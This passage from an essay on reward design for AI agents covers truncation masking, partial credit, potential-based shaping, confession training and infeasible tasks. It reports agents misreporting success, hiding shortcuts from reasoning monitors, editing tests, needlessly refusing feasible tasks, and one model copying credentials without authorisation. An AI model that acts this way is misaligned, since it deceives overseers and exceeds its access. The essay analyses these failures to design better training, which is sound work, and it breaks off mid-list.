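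There is also direct evidence that masking lengthens runs. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on programming problems answered in a single response. When they masked more of the truncated responses, response length grew faster and settled closer to the limit. Masking 30% of them sped up this growth about as much as masking all of them. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then fell.

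Li and colleagues wanted longer responses, so they kept masking but restricted it. They masked a truncated response with a set probability, and only if it wasn't wrong and its last 128 tokens didn't repeat the previous 128. Training was steadier, and final performance was better than with full masking or none. The restriction keeps loops and wrong answers in the training signal, where Golubev and colleagues found them missing.

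Masking is still used to train coding agents. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, part of the training recipe for its Nemotron 3 Super model, turns on a filter for overlong runs, with a limit of 200 turns and one hour in the main coding stage. The overview in *Stage 2* shows the filter turned off in the stages that train other skills. Neither document explains these settings or compares training with and without the filter.

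### Zero, or half the reward for a fix left behind

Scoring truncated runs at zero, like any other failure, pushes the agent to finish in time. *PAEC* (2026) trained a model on reasoning problems with a limit of 3,072 tokens. Roughly a tenth of responses hit the limit at the start of training, but that share fell rapidly and stayed low. The limit discourages useful long reasoning as much as rambling.

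SWE-Master tried giving truncated runs a reward of zero. Nearly a quarter of these runs had already fixed the bug, so the zero reward discouraged their successful debugging as well as their failure to submit. The average reward declined and training eventually collapsed.

The developers' solution was to force a submission when a run hits a limit. The system tests whatever code the agent has left, and the run earns 0.5 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. A working fix that the agent submits itself still earns 1, so the agent always gains by submitting one before the limit.

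SWE-Master compares forced submission with DeepSWE's masking. Under masking, the reward fell continuously until training collapsed, but under forced submission it grew steadily. SWE-Master attributes the difference from DeepSWE's result to its agent having already learned from long worked examples on varied tasks, whereas DeepSWE's agent started without them and trained on easier tasks. This explanation is plausible but untested. Forced submission also differs from masking in two ways, since it rewards truncated runs that pass and discourages those that fail. The experiment therefore can't show which change prevented the collapse.

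The agent did not learn to stop early from forced submission. After reinforcement learning, its runs clustered at 120 to 140 turns, close to the limit of 150, whereas before it had tended to submit sooner. Average length rose from about 94 turns to 111, and the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that the agent fixed rose from 57.8% to 61.4%, so some of the extra work was clearly useful. But longer runs succeeded less often, and an agent that was unlikely to find a fix still had nothing to gain by stopping.

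The half reward can also cause trouble in a scheme with an error penalty, which SWE-Master did not have. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 1 for wrong fixes but applies it only to fixes the agent submits itself. At *p* = 0.6, the agent does best to sit idle until the limit, which is worth 0.3, while submitting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and handing back is worth 0. Applying the penalty to forced submissions as well lowers the value of waiting to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which makes submitting the best choice again.

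### A penalty that rises towards the limit

Golubev and colleagues kept truncated runs in training and made long runs progressively less attractive. Their reward is 1 for a fix that passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and from a chosen number of steps onwards they add

(threshold − steps taken) / (limit − threshold)

This penalty is zero at the threshold and falls linearly to −1 at the limit. It applies to every run that passes the threshold, whether the run succeeds or fails.

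With a threshold of 40 steps and a limit of 80, each step after the fortieth costs 1/40. Suppose the agent has reached step 40 with nothing that works and needs 20 more steps to attempt a fix. At step 60 the penalty is (40 − 60)/40 = −0.5, so a success earns 0.5 and a failure −0.5. Continuing is worth

*p* × 0.5 + (1 − *p*) × (−0.5) = *p* − 0.5

Stopping at step 40 scores 0, so continuing has a higher expected score only if *p* exceeds 0.5. If the agent's current code has a 0.2 chance of passing, stopping to submit it has an expected score of 0.2, and continuing is better only if *p* exceeds 0.7.

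The experiment kept the threshold at 10 steps but raised the limit from 40 turns in the first stage of training to 80 in the second. In this formula, raising the limit lowers the penalty for each step past the threshold, here from 1/30 to 1/70, so a correct fix at step 25 earned 0.5 in the first stage and 0.79 in the second. The lower penalty may partly explain why the agent's runs grew longer in the second stage, although the agent also had twice as much room for text.

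The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.5% after an initial imitation stage to 39.0%, and in the second stage more of its runs ended with a submission. Golubev and colleagues did not train a version without the penalty, so its contribution to these gains is unknown.

Their agent also had no way to hand a task back. The penalty gave it a reason to stop when success was unlikely, but it could stop only by submitting. As with any penalty on failed runs, if all ten runs in a group failed, training would reinforce the quickest failures among those that went past the threshold. The penalty could therefore lead the agent to submit a patch that was unlikely to work early on, instead of continuing without result. Golubev and colleagues acknowledge that their reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", and write that agents in real use need to recognise when to abstain.

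If the agent can hand tasks back, the designer can discourage it from letting the time run out by scoring a truncated run below a hand-back made at the same step. An agent with no prospect of a fix then earns more by reporting that it is stuck. If there is a penalty for errors, the designer also has to make sure the agent can't avoid it by leaving a doubtful fix unsubmitted.

### Faults outside the agent's control

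Masking is the right treatment for a failure the agent did not cause. SWE-Master ran each attempt in a container, an isolated copy of the project and its software, and these containers sometimes failed to start because of hardware or storage problems. SWE-Master masked the affected runs and left them out of the group's rewards. A reward of zero would have discouraged behaviour that had not caused the failure.

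*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) shows that masking some of the tokens within a run leaves the average update unchanged only if the masked tokens are unrelated to the run's advantage. The same reasoning applies to masking whole runs. Runs in which the container fails at random before the agent has acted meet this condition, but runs with a broken tool call on a task the agent would probably have failed do not, nor do runs that hit the limit because the agent is stuck in a loop.

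*Let It Flow* (2025), on training an agent model called ROME, treats outside failures and the agent's own errors alike. Its training system discards runs whose rewards seem unreliable because of temporary failures of outside services, inconsistent tool responses, or repeated illegal tool calls by the agent. Removing these runs may well steady the training, as the paper reports. But discarding runs with illegal calls could let the agent avoid a low score by making such calls, as Composer did. Discarding the outside failures and scoring the illegal calls as failures would prevent this.

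Evaluators make a similar distinction. Epoch AI reports scores for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark separate from Together AI's agent of the same name. In these scores, an agent's timeouts and context overruns count as failures, while errors by the model provider or the infrastructure are excluded.

Some faults are harder to classify because an agent can break its own machine. NVIDIA's coding agents share memory with the computer that hosts them, so its recipe protects the machines with a monitor that stops runaway processes and a filter that blocks commands such as `killall`, which could shut down the training software. If a designer masked every crash, an agent in a similar set-up could learn to crash its machine on hard tasks. Clock-based timeouts are also ambiguous, because a busy server can slow down an agent that is working normally. A limit on steps or tokens depends much less on the server's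 speed.

A designer who masks faults can check whether they are random by comparing how often they occur per step on easy and hard tasks. The comparison is per step because longer runs have more chances to hit a random fault. If the rate is higher on hard tasks or rises during training, the agent may be causing some of the faults.

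## Giving credit for partial work and honest reports

SWE-Master gives half reward for a working fix that the agent never submitted. A coding agent that can't finish usually leaves less than that. It may have reproduced the crash and found the faulty function but not a fix, and an accurate note about that could save the user hours. If every hand-back scores zero, training gives the agent no reason to do this partial work or to describe it truthfully.

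A designer can reward an agent's progress or the accuracy of its report. One agent might find the faulty function but falsely claim to have fixed the bug, while another makes no progress and says so. Rewarding progress favours the first agent, and rewarding accuracy favours the second.

### Stopping after the easy part

Suppose a designer divides the reward of 1 for a correct fix into stages. Reproducing the crash earns 0.2, finding the faulty function earns another 0.2, and the fix itself adds the remaining 0.6. The agent reaches the two milestones easily. The last stage carries an effort charge of 0.4 and succeeds half the time. An agent that stops after the milestones keeps 0.4. If it continues, it expects

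0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.3

so training teaches it to hand the bug back after the easy part. With a single reward of 1 for the fix, continuing would be worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and stopping would be worth 0, so the agent would continue.

The milestones raise the hand-back threshold because they leave less reward for finishing. If they are worth *m* in total, continuing is better only when *p* exceeds *C*/(1 − *m*). With a remaining charge of 0.4, the threshold is 0.40 without milestones and 0.67 with these two. If the milestones were worth 0.6 in total, even an agent certain of success would gain nothing by finishing.

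The agent is right to hand the task back here if a reproduced crash and a located fault are really worth 0.4 to the user, because the last stage then adds 0.3 on average for a charge of 0.4. If they are worth nothing without a fix, it has quit too early. Milestone rewards that the agent keeps should therefore match the value of the unfinished work, but designers often choose them to give a struggling agent something to learn from.

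The designer could also reward milestones only when the fix succeeds, or add milestone rewards to a full reward for the fix.

| When the milestones pay | Stop after both | Attempt the fix | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, and the fix adds 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Stop |
| Only with a correct fix, for a total of 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Attempt |
| At once, and the fix adds 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Attempt |

Rewarding the agent only on completion keeps it working, but an honest partial report then earns 0, the same as an empty message. Adding milestone credit on top of the completion reward also keeps it working, but it rewards the agent for collecting milestones on bugs it cannot fix. If reproducing a crash carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent still gains a net 0.15 each time, whether or not anyone wants the crash reproduced.

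### Credit that the agent has to give back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can guide an agent without changing what it should ultimately do. The designer gives every situation a potential, Φ, a number that can stand for how far along the work is. Each step then earns an extra

Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

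with the first term multiplied by the discount factor if there is one. This is called potential-based shaping.

Under this rule, an agent that loses progress also loses the reward it earned for that progress. In a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for getting closer and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A coding agent that earned 0.1 whenever a test started to pass could likewise break and repair the same test repeatedly. With a potential, the agent would lose 0.1 each time it broke the test.

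Over a whole run, the potentials in the middle cancel, so the total extra reward is the final potential, discounted if necessary, minus the initial one (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022). The initial potential is the same whatever the agent does, so only the final one can affect its choices.

In the running example, Φ is 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent has reproduced the crash and 0.4 once it has found the fault. An agent that hands the bug back at that point would keep 0.4. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential added by the previous one, but no step follows the last to subtract what remains. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run can end fixes this. Handing back then changes the potential by −0.4, so the shaping adds up to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. An attempted fix also loses the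 0.4, whether it succeeds or fails, so it is worth 0.1 on average and the agent continues.

The scheme that taught the agent to quit is, in effect, shaping that takes back its credit unevenly. Compared with a plain reward of 1 for a fix and 0 otherwise, it gives an extra 0.4 to runs that stop or fail and nothing extra to runs that succeed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that any credit remaining at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting that credit to zero is the standard way to guarantee this. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added step reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

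The guarantee requires zero potential at the end of a run. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal carries a reward, this requirement gives every run that misses the goal the same total. Partial work therefore earns nothing in the end, and neither does an honest report of it. The paper's own method keeps the credit for partial work, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning.

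Correct shaping has no effect with basic GRPO. All the runs in a group start from the same bug, so shaping adds the same constant to each run's total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can help only if the algorithm credits individual steps, as a method with a value network does.

### Step rewards that count only with a patch

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* how badly unshaped step rewards can go wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to fix bugs within 15 turns. The model could earn up to 0.4 per step: 0.1 for a correctly formatted response, 0.1 for a tool call that ran, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool. At the end of the run, it received 10 for a fix that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for submitting no changes and −2 for not submitting.

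When these rewards are added together, a model that can hardly ever fix the bug scores higher by never submitting. Fifteen successful tool calls without a submission total 6 − 2 = 4, while submitting a wrong patch on the fifth turn totals 2. Over 100 training steps, the share of SWE-bench Verified runs that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4%. The agent began repeating the search command `grep` until it ran out of turns, while its total reward kept rising.

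Gated Reward Accumulation counts the rewards for individual steps only if the run ends with a non-empty patch. After 75 training steps, 93.8% of runs ended in a submission. On kBench-50, a set of Linux kernel crashes, that share rose from 22% to 86%.

What Sun and colleagues call completion rates count every submission, whether or not it fixes the bug. The agent solved 0.2% of the SWE-bench bugs both before and after this training, and none of the kernel crashes. The share of SWE-bench runs that changed any code before submitting rose only from 19.6% to 22.4%, so submissions that changed nothing rose from 28% of runs to about 71%. The final scores may explain this rise, because an empty submission loses 1 point, running out of turns loses 2, and the agent had no other way to stop. The gate did prevent the collapse, but the agent solved too few bugs for the experiment to show whether step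 rewards help an agent fix more of them.

A wrong patch also opens the gate. An agent that fills all 15 turns with successful tool calls before submitting it can get a reward of 6, three times what it gets for submitting the same patch on the fifth turn. Sun and colleagues tried a stricter gate that counted the steps only when the fix passed, which is the same as rewarding milestones only on completion. Submissions and edits then rose more slowly than with a gate that required only a submission. When the steps always counted, both fell to zero.

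### A bonus for finding the evidence

Yang and colleagues designed the evidence bonus in EchoSpec so that it wouldn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining. At the end of a run, their search agent earns 0.3 if it has retrieved the passage that states the answer, and up to 0.15 for retrieving the articles that lead to it. The bonus depends only on what the agent retrieved, so it is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains. With λ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, answering is worth 0.45 more than abstaining, with or without the bonus. This scheme is in the last row of the milestone table, where credit for progress is added to the full reward.

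The bonus does affect whether the agent searches again. If one more search has a 10% chance of finding the passage, the bonus adds 0.03 to the value of that search, even if the agent would abstain afterwards. This has little effect when the agent is limited to four searches. A coding agent with hundreds of steps and a similar bonus could keep searching long after it had stopped expecting a fix, unless each step carried a large enough penalty.

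Another part of EchoSpec's reward does move the threshold. A correct answer earns only 0.25 if the agent never retrieved the passage that supports it. At λ = 0.1, answering without that passage is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29, compared with 0.09 when the agent has it. A designer may well want the higher threshold, because it discourages lucky guesses.

The measured benefit of the bonus is small. Yang and colleagues planted eight passages repeating a false answer and tested whether agents could still find the right passage. The standard agent, which was first trained on searches by a much larger model, found it 25.8% of the time with the bonus and 26.2% in a single run without. When the initial examples came from the 7-billion-parameter model itself, the bonus raised the figure from 20.5% to 23.5%. The bonus may help mainly when the agent hasn't already learned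 to search well. In this second comparison, abstention on deleted-evidence questions fell from 43.1% to 36.9%, although the bonus doesn't change the threshold. That drop could be chance, since there were only two or three runs on each side.

### When a false claim of success pays

To make an honest partial report worth writing, the designer has to give it a score that the agent keeps. Suppose that score is 0.3. A claim of success earns 1 if the grader accepts it and loses λ if the grader finds it false. If the agent knows its fix is broken and the grader catches such claims with probability *d*, a bluff is worth

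(1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × λ = 1 − *d*(1 + λ)

and this is less than 0.3 only when

*d* > 0.7 / (1 + λ)

With no error penalty, the grader must catch more than 70% of bluffs for honest reports to score higher on average than bluffs. A penalty of 1 lowers this threshold to 35%. The table gives the threshold for other scores.

| Error penalty λ | Honest report earns 0 | Honest report earns 0.3 | Honest report earns 0.6 |
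|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 17.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 7% | 4% |

Choosing scores from the bottom right of this table has a drawback, because both scores also affect agents that might have a working fix. At λ = 3 with 0.6 for a report, the hand-back threshold is 0.9, so the agent should give up a fix that has an 85% chance of being right.

Better detection is the safer way to discourage bluffs, and it also keeps the threshold where the designer intended. With λ = 1 and a reward of 0.3 for a report, the intended threshold is 0.65. If the grader misses half of all wrong fixes, the agent scores higher on average by submitting whenever *p* is above 0.30.

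The grader's detection rate won't stay fixed during training. Training reinforces the false claims that get past the grader, because they score 1, and makes the ones it catches rarer. A grader that catches 60% of an untrained agent's false claims may catch far fewer once the agent has learned which ones succeed.

### What the grader can see

A grader that reads only the agent's closing message is unlikely to catch a bluff. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a Microsoft test environment that checks the records an agent leaves behind. In one case, an agent told a hotel guest that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking was empty. In another, Qwen3.8-27B switched a guest's room and reported the job done in 15 of 20 attempts, although company policy required a manager's approval first.

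The same check can serve as a training reward. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model left that booking alone in all 20 attempts. On a benchmark of 507 tasks, the number it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. This is good evidence that grading the result can make an agent more dependable. But if the grader checks only the records, an agent that admits it couldn't make the change fails just like one that falsely claims it did. To reward the honest agent, the grader has to compare the agent's message with the records.

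Some reports make claims that can't be checked against any record, so designers use a language model to judge them. The agent can then learn to write whatever persuades the judge. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives a small example. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even though the first sentence didn't have 12 words.

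Partial credit also encourages smaller bluffs. Suppose an agent earns 0.3 for reporting that it reproduced a crash and 0 for admitting that it found nothing. If a false claim also scores 0 when the grader catches it, an agent that found nothing can only gain by claiming to have reproduced the crash. If a caught claim lost 0.3 instead, the grader would need to catch more than half of the false claims for bluffing to lower the agent's reward on average. A designer can make false claims easier to catch by rewarding only progress that the grader can repeat, such as a script that makes the program crash.

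Another solution is to pay the same for any accurate report, however little progress it describes. Admitting failure then loses nothing. (Rewarding an agent for admitting that a task is impossible raises a further problem, because the designer must know which tasks are.)

### A separate reward for owning up

OpenAI tested this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After giving its main answer, the model is then told to write a "confession" that lists what the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether it did each of those things, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never changes the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps whatever reward it gained by cheating and earns more by admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this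 to an anonymous tip line where callers can report their own offences and still keep the proceeds.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to report it in its confession in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all responses, including those that followed the instructions, so the share of violations that went unreported is higher. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected. Confessions stayed effective when the model wrote its main answer without reasoning first.

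A model could learn to game the confession judge just as it learns to game any other. OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. Over training, the answers scored higher with the weak judge, but a stronger evaluator found them less accurate. The confessions improved, and by the end the model admitted to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that gets past a judge. That seems plausible when confessing carries no penalty. However, the experiments used little compute and data, so longer training might still produce false stories that get past the judge.

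Confession training doesn't remove the reward for bluffing. Suppose an accurate confession earns 0.3. A bluff that the grader misses scores 1 on the task and 1.3 in total, while an honest hand-back scores 0 on the task and 0.3 in total. The difference is still 1, because the confession adds the same amount to both, as the evidence bonus does in EchoSpec. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The designer still needs an error penalty and a grader that catches enough bluffs to make bluffing score lower on average than handing back.

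Feeding the confessions back into the main reward would catch many bluffs that the grader misses, but it would also give the model a reason not to confess. A model that admitted to a broken fix would lose the reward of 1 for it and get only 0.3 for the truthful confession. Confessions can safely affect what happens to the work in actual use. For example, a system could ask for one before accepting a patch and return the task to the user if the agent admits that the patch is incomplete.

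### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

In one training run at Google, a model lost reward for mentioning a shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and played no part in any released model.

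During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often, although this is only one pair of runs.

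Google says in its safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, or using those systems' output as a training signal.

The Google result concerns reasoning, and the effect might differ for a note written for the user. But deducting points when a hand-back note admits to a skipped test creates the same incentive, since the agent can avoid the deduction by leaving the admission out. It would be safer for the grader to check directly for skipped tests and deduct the same points whether or not the note mentions them.

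Training can also make a model's reasoning more open. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first taught a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer. They then ran reinforcement learning on tasks where following misleading hints earned a high reward. Afterwards, the model exploited a hint without acknowledging it in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The model with the extra training acknowledged the hints' influence 94% of the time, and the other 10%. These figures imply that both models followed the misleading hints in nearly every response, because both received the same reward for doing so.

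## Choosing the mix of feasible and infeasible training tasks

Rewarding an agent for admitting that a task is infeasible has an effect only if some of its training tasks are infeasible. An infeasible task is one that nobody could complete with the information, tools or time given, such as fixing a bug whose cause lies in a file the agent can't open. The same rewards can teach an agent to hand tasks back or to keep going, depending on how many of its training tasks are infeasible.

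### When every training task has a solution

With an error penalty of 1, training makes the agent hand back less often on bugs it usually fixes and more often on bugs it usually gets wrong. An agent trained only on the easier bugs rarely sees a case where it should hand the task back, so it has little chance to learn to recognize one.

Developers can create this situation by accident. Before training their search agent, Zhang and colleagues dropped the questions that it always or never answered correctly in a trial. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the agent learns nothing from such questions. But once hand-backs have their own score, this filter removes the never-solved questions, which are the clearest examples of when to hand back.

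Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of training only on feasible tasks. They trained four small open models on competition maths problems that all had solutions, then tested them on maths word problems that had none, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained on 1% or less after training.

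### How many infeasible tasks to add

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced some of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a number the solution needs. The model earned a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

After training with 10% of the problems replaced, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by 8 on AMC23, a contest set of only 40 problems. On SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no known answer, its abstention rate rose from 1% to 94%.

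Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware result as a sign that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. However, they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all their answerable test questions were in maths. A model that abstained on every factual question would therefore have scored 100%.

The right share of unanswerable training problems also varied between models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still answered nearly everything when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but at 30% it abstained on about 90% of the unanswerable questions. Raising the share from zero to half reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%.

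A large share of infeasible tasks is risky under this reward because it can make handing everything back more rewarding than attempting everything. Let *u* be the share of infeasible tasks and *s* the agent's success rate on the feasible ones. If the agent can't tell the two apart, it earns *u* on average by handing everything back and (1 − *u*)*s* by attempting everything. Handing everything back earns more when *s* is below *u*/(1 − *u*).

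| Share of infeasible tasks | Success rate below which handing everything back earns more |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

An agent that can recognise infeasible tasks gets more reward by handing back only those, but a weak agent may settle on handing back every task before it learns to recognise the infeasible ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained their search agent on several mixes of answerable and unanswerable questions before turning to the adaptive hand-back reward. They used a right-or-wrong reward, which presumably counted abstaining as right when a question was unanswerable. Every question in the test sets below had an answer.

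| Unanswerable share in training | No warm start: handed back | Correct | Warm start: handed back | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

The break-even figures may explain part of this contrast. Without a warm start, the agent reached only 47% after full training on answerable questions, so early in training it was probably below 43%, where handing everything back earns more reward than answering. The warm-started agent began at 53% and handed back none of the test questions, so its training groups probably contained almost no hand-backs to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either explanation. But the same 30% share produced far too many hand-backs in one agent and almost none in the other, so a designer needs to measure the starting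 agent before choosing the share.

### Penalising hand-backs on feasible tasks

A designer who knows which tasks are feasible can also penalize the agent for handing one of them back. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that had first been trained to imitate 4,600 worked examples. About 30% of the questions used in reinforcement learning were unanswerable and came from Shi and colleagues' data. On these, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and the model earned another 0.7 if it correctly named what was missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1.

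| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained on the mix, no penalty for abstaining | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Trained on the mix, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Trained on the mix, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

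The penalty prevented many premature abstentions. Liang and colleagues conclude that their final model preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the untrained model. But it was 10 percentage points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions, and it abstained on a fifth of the questions it should have answered.

The penalty for handing back feasible tasks also has a side effect, because a feasible task can still be too hard for this agent. If the coding agent has a 0.05 probability of fixing a fixable bug, submitting has an expected reward of 0.05 under this scheme and handing back earns −1, so the agent learns to submit fixes that will probably fail. A large enough error penalty corrects this. With λ = 3, handing back a feasible task becomes the better choice once *p* falls below 0.5. Without the penalty for handing back, the threshold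 would be 0.75.

### Infeasible tasks in GPT-5's training

OpenAI has used infeasible tasks to train an agent that works with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that earlier reasoning models sometimes claimed to have finished work they hadn't done. The company therefore placed the reasoning version of GPT-5 in tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks came from settings where the problem had been worst:

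- coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access or a job too large for the model
- questions that needed a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors
- requests with an important input removed, such as a question about an image that wasn't there

OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

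| Test | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 | Deceptive responses, o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about missing images | 9% | 87% |

These improvements are large, but we can't tell how much of them came from the infeasible tasks. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI gives no results for a version trained without those tasks. The tests also closely resemble the training. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline, where GPT-5 abstained on 53% and o3 on 44%. OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-5 gave up on solvable versions of the coding and browsing tasks, so it may also have handed back more tasks that it could have finished.

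Later models had mixed results on these tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. With broken browsing tools, the rate fell only from 9.4% to 9.1%. On impossible coding tasks it rose from 17.6% to 25.6%, partly because GPT-5.2 tended to write a codebase from scratch when the one it had been given didn't match the task. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt, but handing the task back would still have served the user better.

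The rate for missing images rose from 34.3% to 88.8% under prompts that required a strict format, such as a single integer. OpenAI attributes this to the model putting the format ahead of abstaining. That can't be the whole cause, because the rate also rose under lenient formats, from 34.1% to 54%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports another mixed result. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In coding work inside OpenAI, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to persist beyond what the user intended, although the absolute rate was low. In one case, a job couldn't read its cloud files, so the model, without the user's authorisation, searched for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The task may well have been infeasible with the access the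 user had given, and the model should have reported the obstacle.

OpenAI later tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so this result can't be credited to infeasible training tasks either. OpenAI also warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

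### Giving the agent a clear way to stop

Some of this behaviour depends on whether the agent has an obvious way to hand a task back. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. One version contained 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with tests that also contradicted one another. They prompted the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, but GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the tasks.

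The researchers then gave the agents a fixed phrase to submit when a task contained an error. Submitting it ended the run immediately and flagged the task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks by a relatively small amount.

Part of the drop could come from agents having fewer chances to cheat. Without the phrase, an agent that stopped to explain the problem was told that its submission had failed, and it had to continue. But allowing several submissions instead of one had raised cheating only from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models, so this probably isn't the main reason.

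GPT-5 and o3 could already recognise many of the impossible tasks in Zhong and colleagues' study without additional training. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, in the prompt of a model they had not trained, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%. A designer should therefore add an explicit hand-back action and measure its effect before deciding how many infeasible tasks training needs.

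### Building matched pairs

If infeasible tasks look different from feasible ones, the agent can learn to recognise them without investigating. Suppose 30% of training tasks are infeasible, and half of those mention a missing network connection, compared with 2% of feasible tasks. A task that mentions a missing connection is then infeasible 91% of the time, so the agent earns a high reward by handing it back immediately. In real use, perhaps only 5% of tasks are infeasible, and 10% of feasible tasks mention a missing connection. If half of the infeasible tasks still mention one, nearly four in five of these hand-backs would be premature.

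Matched pairs remove such cues. Each pair has a feasible and an infeasible version of the same task that differ only in the detail that decides whether the task can succeed. For example, the bug report in both versions might mention the missing connection, but only one version has the package that the fix needs already installed. The agent then can't use the mention to judge feasibility and has to check for the package. Yang and colleagues' deleted-evidence questions are a form of this for search agents.

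A designer could build a coding pair in these steps:

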